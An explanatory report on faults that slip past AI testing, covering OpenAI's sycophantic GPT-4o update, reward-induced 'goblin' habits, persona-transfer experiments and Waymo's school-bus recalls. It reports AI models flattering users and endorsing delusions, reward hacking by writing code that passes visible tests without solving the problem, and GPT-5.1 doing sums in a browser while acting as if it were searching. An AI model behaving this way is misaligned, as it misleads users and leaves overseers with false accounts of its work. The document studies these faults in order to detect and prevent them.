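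*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models for habits such as flattery and posing as human. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest violation rate. It broke at least one rule in 39% of 229 recorded multi-turn conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. Part of the increase is because each conversation gave it several chances to break a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell in the ranking from fifth and sixth on opening messages to 11th and 14th in the longer conversations.

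Errors can also build up in a file over many separate sessions. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit a document and then reverse the edit, using a new session for each step. A perfect model would recover the original every time. After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

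GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two editing steps and 71.5% after 20. If each pair of steps had done as much proportional damage as the first, the final score would have been about 56%, so the damage accumulated without any sign that the editing got worse. A short test could still mislead a buyer, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48% and 64%.

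### What a test of duration would need

To test for these faults, testers first have to create a conversation history. Ideally, they ask the same question in a fresh session and again after histories of several lengths, so that they don't mistake harder questions for a decline in performance. They also need to run each history more than once, because long conversations make the results less consistent.

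Idle time is easy to simulate because engineers can set a program's clock forward. A scripted session with a simulated one-hour break and a few more messages would probably have exposed the Claude Code bug, if the display experiment was off. Experiments like that one are harder to cover, because ten settings that can each be on or off produce 1,024 combinations, and a fault may appear only with a particular combination and a particular history.

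Salmani and Lewis tested every possible short conversation by letting each side choose between two messages at every turn, which gave 2,048 paths after 11 turns. After 101 turns there would have been about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths, too many to test, so they sampled the long conversations. Replies in the same conversation are not independent, so each conversation counts as one trial. By the rule of three, a fault could still occur in 1% of long conversations even if a test of 300 finds no failures.

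Long conversations cost more because a model normally processes the whole history at every turn. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the model processes about 50,000 tokens over 100 separate one-exchange chats, but about 2.5 million over one conversation of 100 exchanges. Caching reduces the cost of this repetition.

Laban and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their 200,000 short conversations in 2025, or 2.5 cents each. Without caching, conversations 20 times as long would cost roughly 400 times as much, or $10 each. Comparing two versions of a model with 3,800 conversations each, enough to tell a 70% success rate from 67%, would then cost about $76,000. A large company could afford that for a major release, but perhaps not for every line added to a system prompt.

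Huang and colleagues gave each model a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and judged only the model's next reply. In the example above, testing a reply at the 100th exchange this way would take about 50,000 tokens instead of 2.5 million. However, another model wrote the earlier replies, so the test cannot detect a new model's own mistakes building up.

Toys are slower to test because spoken conversations run in real time. Ten toys running at once would need 30 hours to complete 300 hour-long conversations. A toymaker could test the underlying model much faster by text, but would miss faults in the rest of the toy. Miko 3, for example, sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and started talking about the game.

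## Changes of manner that no test was measuring

Testers can send enough prompts, recreate the right history and still pass a faulty model because nobody scored the faulty part of its answers. An unmeasured fault is one that none of a maker's checks would count as a failure, even when it appears during testing.

A fault that no test measures can be very common and still go undetected. If a fault appears in a fraction p of answers, and the checks count it as a failure with probability q when it appears, the chance of catching it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. A rare fault has a small p, so testers can compensate with more prompts. A state-dependent fault has a p of zero until testers create the history that triggers it. An unmeasured fault has a q of zero, so a model could flatter the user in 2,000 of 10,000 test answers and still get a perfect score.

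Changes of manner, such as a new tone or a greater readiness to agree, often go undetected in testing because many tests check only whether an answer is correct. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) points out that fixed evaluations can detect only what they were designed to measure.

### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of truthful or useful answers. According to OpenAI, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements.

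The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

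Some invented numbers show how changes that look fine separately can do this together. Say the main signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 8. If the thumbs signal carries 15% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 5.85 to 5.45. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 5.9 to 5.7. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight to the thumbs signal would pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

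OpenAI evaluated the combined model, and the offline results generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that staff narrowed many candidates to a handful and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back the next day.

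Only the experts' hands-on check gave a warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Depending on the account, the company overruled either a vague hunch or a correct diagnosis. It had no sycophancy evaluation to settle the matter, although a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022.

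Users complained as soon as OpenAI released the update. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

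The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. A/B tests also miss any fault that the old and new versions share, because they measure only the difference between the two.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only about four days, so most of these people were probably talking to other versions. The cases also do not by themselves show that the chatbot caused the crises.

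### Why users' approval misled the company

The flattery did affect the A/B test results, but it showed up as a benefit. The test was also a poor check on the new reward, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts such as quarrels between friends. In one, participants discussed one of their own real conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that measured only ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic version,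 and a larger test would have made the company more confident.

People seem to like sycophantic chatbots partly because they feel understood. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

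More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different standing instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. The model finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instruction, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the extremely agreeable version much the same as the ordinary one, so their ratings did not reveal the drop from 59.6% to 8.7%.

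These participants discussed opinions rather than the factual questions, so they had little chance to catch the model giving in on a fact. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Even so, two fairly different sets of results lead to the same practical conclusion that high ratings are weak evidence against sycophancy.

It is less obvious why people who tried HH liked it when so many users hated it a few days later. OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. People may enjoy a compliment once but find it grating when it appears in every answer. Those who complained in public may also have differed from the typical user in the test.

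### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now treats behaviour problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It promised to do so based on expert judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

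Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. He is probably right in this case, but deferring to testers looks like an easier rule in hindsight than it is in practice. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel that an update is slightly off and turn out to be wrong. If they feel that way about half of all good updates, a company that always deferred to them would never release that half.

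Measuring sycophancy helped. OpenAI said GPT-5 cut it by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. But *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, and so far they have been right. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-6 to reduce excessive flattery for people on its free and cheapest plans.

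The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company that does measure the problem can also miss it by looking only at a single average. In figures from Anthropic that Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

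### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's models also began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming.

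The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and staff found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in all others.

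OpenAI pieced together this sequence:

1. One reward signal in training was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When engineers compared answers to the same task, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.
2. Training under the Nerdy prompt therefore made the words more common in Nerdy answers.
3. Mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred.
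4. Engineers reused answers written by the models as examples for further training. Those answers contained the creatures, so the next round of training reinforced the habit.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. OpenAI measured the reward's bias directly but did not publish its size. It also found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with an unexpected number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But it has not described training the same model without those examples for comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reuse contributed.

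OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI staff noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures as soon as they tried the model in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, they added a prompt instruction never to mention them "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

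### A joke or a warning

Many people found the goblins funny. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* describes a wave of memes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined in by asking for extra goblins in GPT-6. On this view, the episode has little to do with safety. The habit lasted because it was harmless and nobody hurried to stop it. Engineers would have acted quickly on a dangerous one.

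Others take it as a warning, because a reward for one personality changed the model's behaviour in settings where the reward did not apply. A harmful habit could presumably spread in the same way as this harmless one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this in two small open models. They trained copies of each model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted mentions under other prompts. They did the same with sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer, and with reward hacking, in which the model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

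How far a habit spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training. One model that learned to mention goblins under the bland prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Reward hacking learned in the same way occurred at a rate of about 69% under both. Training prompts that made the model behave less like its usual self tended to confine a habit to those prompts. In one set of experiments with such prompts, goblins appeared in 64% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere.

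Earlier training could make the habit spread beyond the prompt used to teach it. A model that had already learned the goblin habit with no system prompt mentioned goblins in 46% of answers under other prompts, and further goblin training under a single prompt raised this to 68%. This fits OpenAI's account of reused answers, since examples that teach a habit in ordinary settings could make the effects of later training spread further. The match is loose, though, because OpenAI's models learned the habit through rewards, while the small models learned it from examples.

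The most worrying result is that a harmless habit made it easier for a harmful one to spread. After goblin training with no system prompt, sycophancy that the model later learned under another prompt was less confined to that prompt, and the gap between the two settings shrank from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4.

These experiments make it hard to dismiss the goblins as trivial. The goblins are good evidence of how habits spread, but weaker evidence of how long a harmful habit would last, because OpenAI noticed this one early and tolerated it. That would depend largely on how easy the harmful habit was to spot. Engineers could search for "goblin" and compare answers with and without it, but no single word identifies excessive agreement, or the "calculator hacking" in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser to do sums while acting as if it were searching.

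### Can a growing checklist catch the next one?

After an incident, a company typically adds a check for the fault it missed. The check makes that fault less likely to return, as the improvement in GPT-5 suggests, but it does much less to prevent a new one. The sycophancy evaluations that OpenAI promised in May 2025 did not help with the creature words that became noticeable in November.

Even a fault that is already on the list can take a form that the check doesn't cover. Naveed and Fain scored their four versions of one model on several kinds of sycophancy:

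| Instruction to the model | Validated the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 50% | 20% | 82% |
| None | 78% | 50% | 60% |
| Be supportive | 94% | 59% | 45% |
| Agree with the user | 94% | 72% | 9% |

A company that tested only for validation would see no difference between the last two versions, although, when challenged, one was right five times as often as the other.

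A long checklist also produces false alarms. If a company runs 100 independent checks on a release with nothing wrong, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, it should expect about five false alarms. The chance of getting none is only 0.6%. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but let more small changes through.

Another approach is to compare answers from two versions of a model without deciding in advance what to look for. Kempf and colleagues gave 1,000 real user prompts to both versions. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a claim such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers then checked the claims on another 500 prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar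 method, in which a model is typically given 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, which a statistical test on other pairs then confirms or rejects.

Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. A similar comparison would very likely have revealed the flattery in GPT-4o, unless the older version was equally flattering.

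Comparing pairs of answers from the old and new versions would probably have missed the early rise in goblin mentions. OpenAI has published how much the mentions rose but not how common they were. If they went from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain on average 0.1 mentions from the old version and 0.275 from the new one. Statistical alarms that track word frequencies in real use are better suited to detecting changes that small.

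The method also missed a hidden assumption when Kempf and colleagues tried it on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. It detected that the model's answers were shorter and poorer, but not the assumption, which the model did not state in any of its answers to the 1,000 prompts.

Engineers can also try to prevent unwanted habits without naming them. During training, Zhao and colleagues penalised a model for departing from its original behaviour when it had no system prompt. Goblin mentions outside the training prompt fell from 39% to 4.5%, while the model still mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the prompt where it was supposed to. In a separate coding experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. Because the penalty preserves the original model's behaviour, it would also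 preserve any faults in that behaviour. It would also hinder a company that wanted to change the default personality, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

However a change is found, someone still has to decide whether it matters. In November 2025, OpenAI had figures showing that the word "goblin" had become more common, but it did not investigate because a few extra uses did no harm. If it had asked why, it might have found the misdirected reward months earlier, possibly in time to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5.

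## Faults sent to a whole fleet by a software update

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. Waymo's robotaxis normally do so, but in September 2025, after a software update, some of them stopped or slowed and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

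The cause was an interaction fault, in which two parts of a system are each acceptable alone but fail together. The flattering ChatGPT update was probably another example, since OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Testing the parts separately cannot reveal such a fault, and a product with 100 features has 4,950 pairs to test.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's software tries not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature was already in the cars when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. According to Waymo's recall report, the old feature and the new method combined as follows:

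1. The robotaxi stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes calculated that the robotaxi might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The old feature then moved the robotaxi on to clear the path.

Waymo did not explain what the new method got wrong. Presumably it sometimes predicted that the bus was about to pull away. The company kept both parts but now gives staying still for a loading school bus priority over getting out of the way.

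The fault was probably too rare for a small test to catch. A Waymo executive said in January 2026 that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that means at least 2,000, the fleet had about 16,000 encounters in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the repair. Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the fault, or fewer than 1 per 1,300 encounters. Many passings must have gone uncited, but even if the fault occurred ten times as often as the citations, a test with 50 encounters would have missed it about two times in three.

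### From release to recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release is in wide use |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traced to the fault: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Period of the 12 citations |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of passings and find the cause |
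| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Even an urgent fix took 18 days to reach the whole fleet after the committee approved it. Part of that time went to validation and a gradual rollout, which guard against a fix that causes new faults. The last of the 12 citations came during the rollout, three days before the final cars received the fix.

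Waymo reported a 100% defect rate for its 3,067 vehicles, meaning that every car had the faulty software. The rate doesn't measure how many cars drove past a bus. The 12 citations involved at most 12 cars, or 0.4% of the fleet.

### Who noticed first

Waymo says its own field monitoring identified the event on 22 September. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the reason and describes a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus.

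Waymo and NHTSA may be describing one event or two on the same day. In NHTSA's account, the car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Waymo mentions only a car that slowed to 5 mph and continued.

The school district in Austin, Texas, installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor screens the footage, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. By 20 November, the district had documented Waymo cars passing its buses 19 times.

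Waymo's account is plausible, since the company can examine its own cars' data. But it only later recognised the September event as the first example of the fault. It has not said which day in October its engineers found the cause, so they may have found it before or after NHTSA opened its investigation. By then the company had also begun to receive citations.

In December, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking how the company first learned of each incident and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The answers could show who first noticed the fault and how rare it was. If Waymo fails to respond, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

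The August release cannot explain every case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one apparently happened months before the release. Waymo says in its report that engineers were studying "increased rates" of passings, which implies that cars had occasionally passed buses before the increase.

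### How a software recall works

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicle software before release. When manufacturers find a safety defect, they must file a report that describes the defect, the vehicles, the sequence of events and the remedy. The maker of an ordinary car then notifies owners and offers a free repair. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates them itself, so it had no owners to notify. All the cars had received the fix more than three weeks before the December recall, so the recall changed nothing in them.

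Waymo has often updated its fleet before filing a recall. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) concerned two incidents in Phoenix on the same day in December 2023, and the company had updated its whole fleet a month before it filed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records a recall that Waymo filed in May 2025 for software older than a November 2024 release. A company can also file before it has a permanent remedy, but NHTSA then requires an amended report that describes the remedy.

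For a fleet like Waymo's, a recall mainly creates a public record and gives the regulator a specific repair to hold the company to. Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, and NHTSA did not order this one. But on 24 November the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later.

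### A wrong answer from a person

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. The best-documented case is from 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m., a school bus in Austin stopped for students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from another location: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

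On video from the bus, this incident would look much like the fault in the recall, because the car stopped and then drove on too early. But the immediate cause here was wrong information that a person gave the software after it had stopped the car.

It is harder to say whether this was a shared defect. One person made the mistake, but the whole fleet presumably used the same procedure, which let a single wrong answer send a car past a bus. Waymo could instead require two assistants to agree before a car passes. If an assistant wrongly answers no to one in 1,000 questions about buses that are loading, and the fleet sends 1,000 such questions a week, one assistant would send a car past a loading bus about once a week. With two assistants whose mistakes were independent, this would happen about once in 19 years. In practice, the same unclear picture might mislead both, and waiting for a second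 answer would leave more cars standing in traffic.

NHTSA had asked Waymo in December, before this incident, what part remote assistants play when a car meets a stopped school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, which would put its findings in early 2027.

### Whether the fix worked

Waymo may have repaired the exact fault it described and still have cars that pass stopped school buses for other reasons. An engineer could then reasonably call the fault fixed, while a school district, which cares whether the cars stop, could reasonably disagree.

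In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo said it used the session to collect data on different light patterns. The district reported two or three more violations after the test. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, in which a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. A parking-lot test can show whether a car recognises a bus's lights, but it is unlikely to reproduce the surrounding traffic or a remote assistant's mistake.

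The district counted 19 passings in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, to 20 November, and five more in the next eight weeks, which included holidays, for a total of 24 by mid-January. These numbers are consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but they are small enough that chance could explain much of the drop in the rate.

The newest official evidence looks worse for Waymo. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency has not concluded that the fix failed and will investigate what caused the later incidents.

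"Most" is hard to interpret without knowing the periods compared. About 13 weeks passed between the August release and the end of the repair, and almost 51 between the repair and the query. If 40% of incidents fell in the first period and 60% in the second, the weekly rate dropped by about 60%. But if NHTSA's count ended in February 2026, the same split would mean that the rate rose. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot work out which case is closer to the truth.

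Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. At the winter's rate of five passings in eight weeks, Austin would have had about 12 in the roughly 20 school weeks between then and the query, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 100,000. So if Waymo's statement is right and it kept driving there as much as before, something improved after the winter. The November update probably removed one of several causes, and later changes may have dealt with others.

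### The recalls of 2026

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The figures for the first two come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The figures for the two November filings come mostly from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

| Fault | Vehicles | Reported events | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing but not stopping for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | One, on 20 April | Limits on where and when cars drive, from the same day, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
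| Entering freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Six in Phoenix in April, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May | Freeway restrictions, then a software update from 16 to 29 June |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Eleven between 1 October and 9 November | No freeway trips until Waymo has a remedy |
| Moving off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | A collision on 8 May | Software update from mid-September to 6 November |

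Some of these faults may have been present for years rather than introduced by a recent update, since the flood and construction recalls cover driving systems dating back to March 2022. A fault in freeway driving had little chance to appear until Waymo expanded its freeway service in 2025.

In the flood case, the car detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. The construction-zone fault partly resembles the school-bus one, because the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that one passenger said his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it.

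The collision in May came from a state-dependent fault, in which an action is wrong only because of what happened earlier. Officers were directing traffic by hand, and the robotaxi stopped when one of them signalled. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward despite the earlier signal and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

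The closed-lane incidents raise the same question as the school-bus incidents, since they began about three months after Waymo updated its cars to handle construction zones better. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The department cited three cars that had entered construction zones and another that tried to get around a police car slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

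Restricting where the cars drive is often the fastest protection, because it works before anyone understands the cause. Waymo did this within a day of the flood event. It refused in Austin, where the district had asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Stopping during those hours would have reduced service by about eight hours a day, but it would have prevented most of the later passings there.

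### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo defends its record by reporting that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers do. According to NPR, independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. Human drivers also often fail to stop for school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus that the Waymo car did.

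Waymo also claims that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, which is harder to check. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations when Waymo's count reached 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus, and the published figures do not include their share of those vehicles.

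A police official in Austin made a different argument, that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because if 7,000 violations fell at random on half a million drivers, more than 98% of recipients would get only one, even if fines had no effect on their driving. It also treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver.

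Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in it is present wherever they meet a school bus, whereas a person who misunderstands the law endangers only the children on their own route. The shared fault does not by itself make the fleet more dangerous than a group of separate drivers, because the same average rate of passing school buses would produce the same expected number of passings. But an update can change the behaviour of the whole fleet within weeks, while human driving habits usually change slowly. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed a fault introduced in August.

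Crash statistics are also of little use for assessing a behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. Austin and Atlanta recorded 30 passings by mid-January, and none led to a collision. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision rate as high as 1 in 10 passings. The real risk is probably much lower, because the systems that detect pedestrians kept working, but 30 passings are too few to show how much lower.

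## What user reports can and cannot reveal

A parent who sees a robotaxi drive past a stopped school bus can report it the same day, long before the fault would show up in crash statistics. Users also complained about the flattering ChatGPT update and about Anthropic's misrouted requests before OpenAI or Anthropic understood what was wrong.

User reports, like any detector, produce hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a fault that people report and the maker recognises. A miss is a fault that nobody reports, or that the maker fails to pick out from other complaints. A false alarm is a complaint that something has got worse when it hasn't.

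Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million messages a day, and one in 100 people who meet a fault reports it. A fault in 1% of messages then produces 1,000 reports a day. A fault in 1 of 200,000 messages appears 50 times a day and produces one report every two days. If the company already gets 1,000 complaints a day about other things, that number will typically vary by about 30 a day by chance alone. A simple count would therefore reveal the common fault at once but would never reveal the rare one. To catch the rare fault, somebody would have to read a report of it and realise that it described something new.

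### What users notice that testers miss

Users spend far more time with a product than testers do, and they use it in ways testers don't think of. After reading about the Claude Code bug that affected idle sessions, Willison counted 11 sessions on his computer that he had left for an hour or more. He estimated he spent more time prompting in these old sessions than in new ones, so tests that always start a fresh session would miss most of his use.

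Regular users also remember how the product used to behave. Someone who gives a coding agent the same kind of work every day may notice a change that no stored test covers, although memory is not very accurate.

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people find harmful behaviour in software through ordinary use. In the 15 cases they collected, typically somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, users propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault. When Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, they posted test images and checked each other's findings. Twitter said it had tested the feature for bias before using it.

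In another case that Shen and colleagues cite, a team spent many months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Testers may lack the background to recognise such a mistake, or may never see the product in the setting where it matters.

These cases are good evidence that users can find faults that experts miss, but they do not show how often this happens. Shen and colleagues found the cases by searching news and social media, where a fault that nobody noticed would not appear. Some of the "everyday users" were experts. Latanya Sweeney, for example, was a professor with relevant technical knowledge who audited Google's advertising after a casual search linked her name with an arrest record. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm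 Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites later behavioural studies of why users, alone and in groups, often succeed where formal audits fail.

### Why complaints are a poor count of faults

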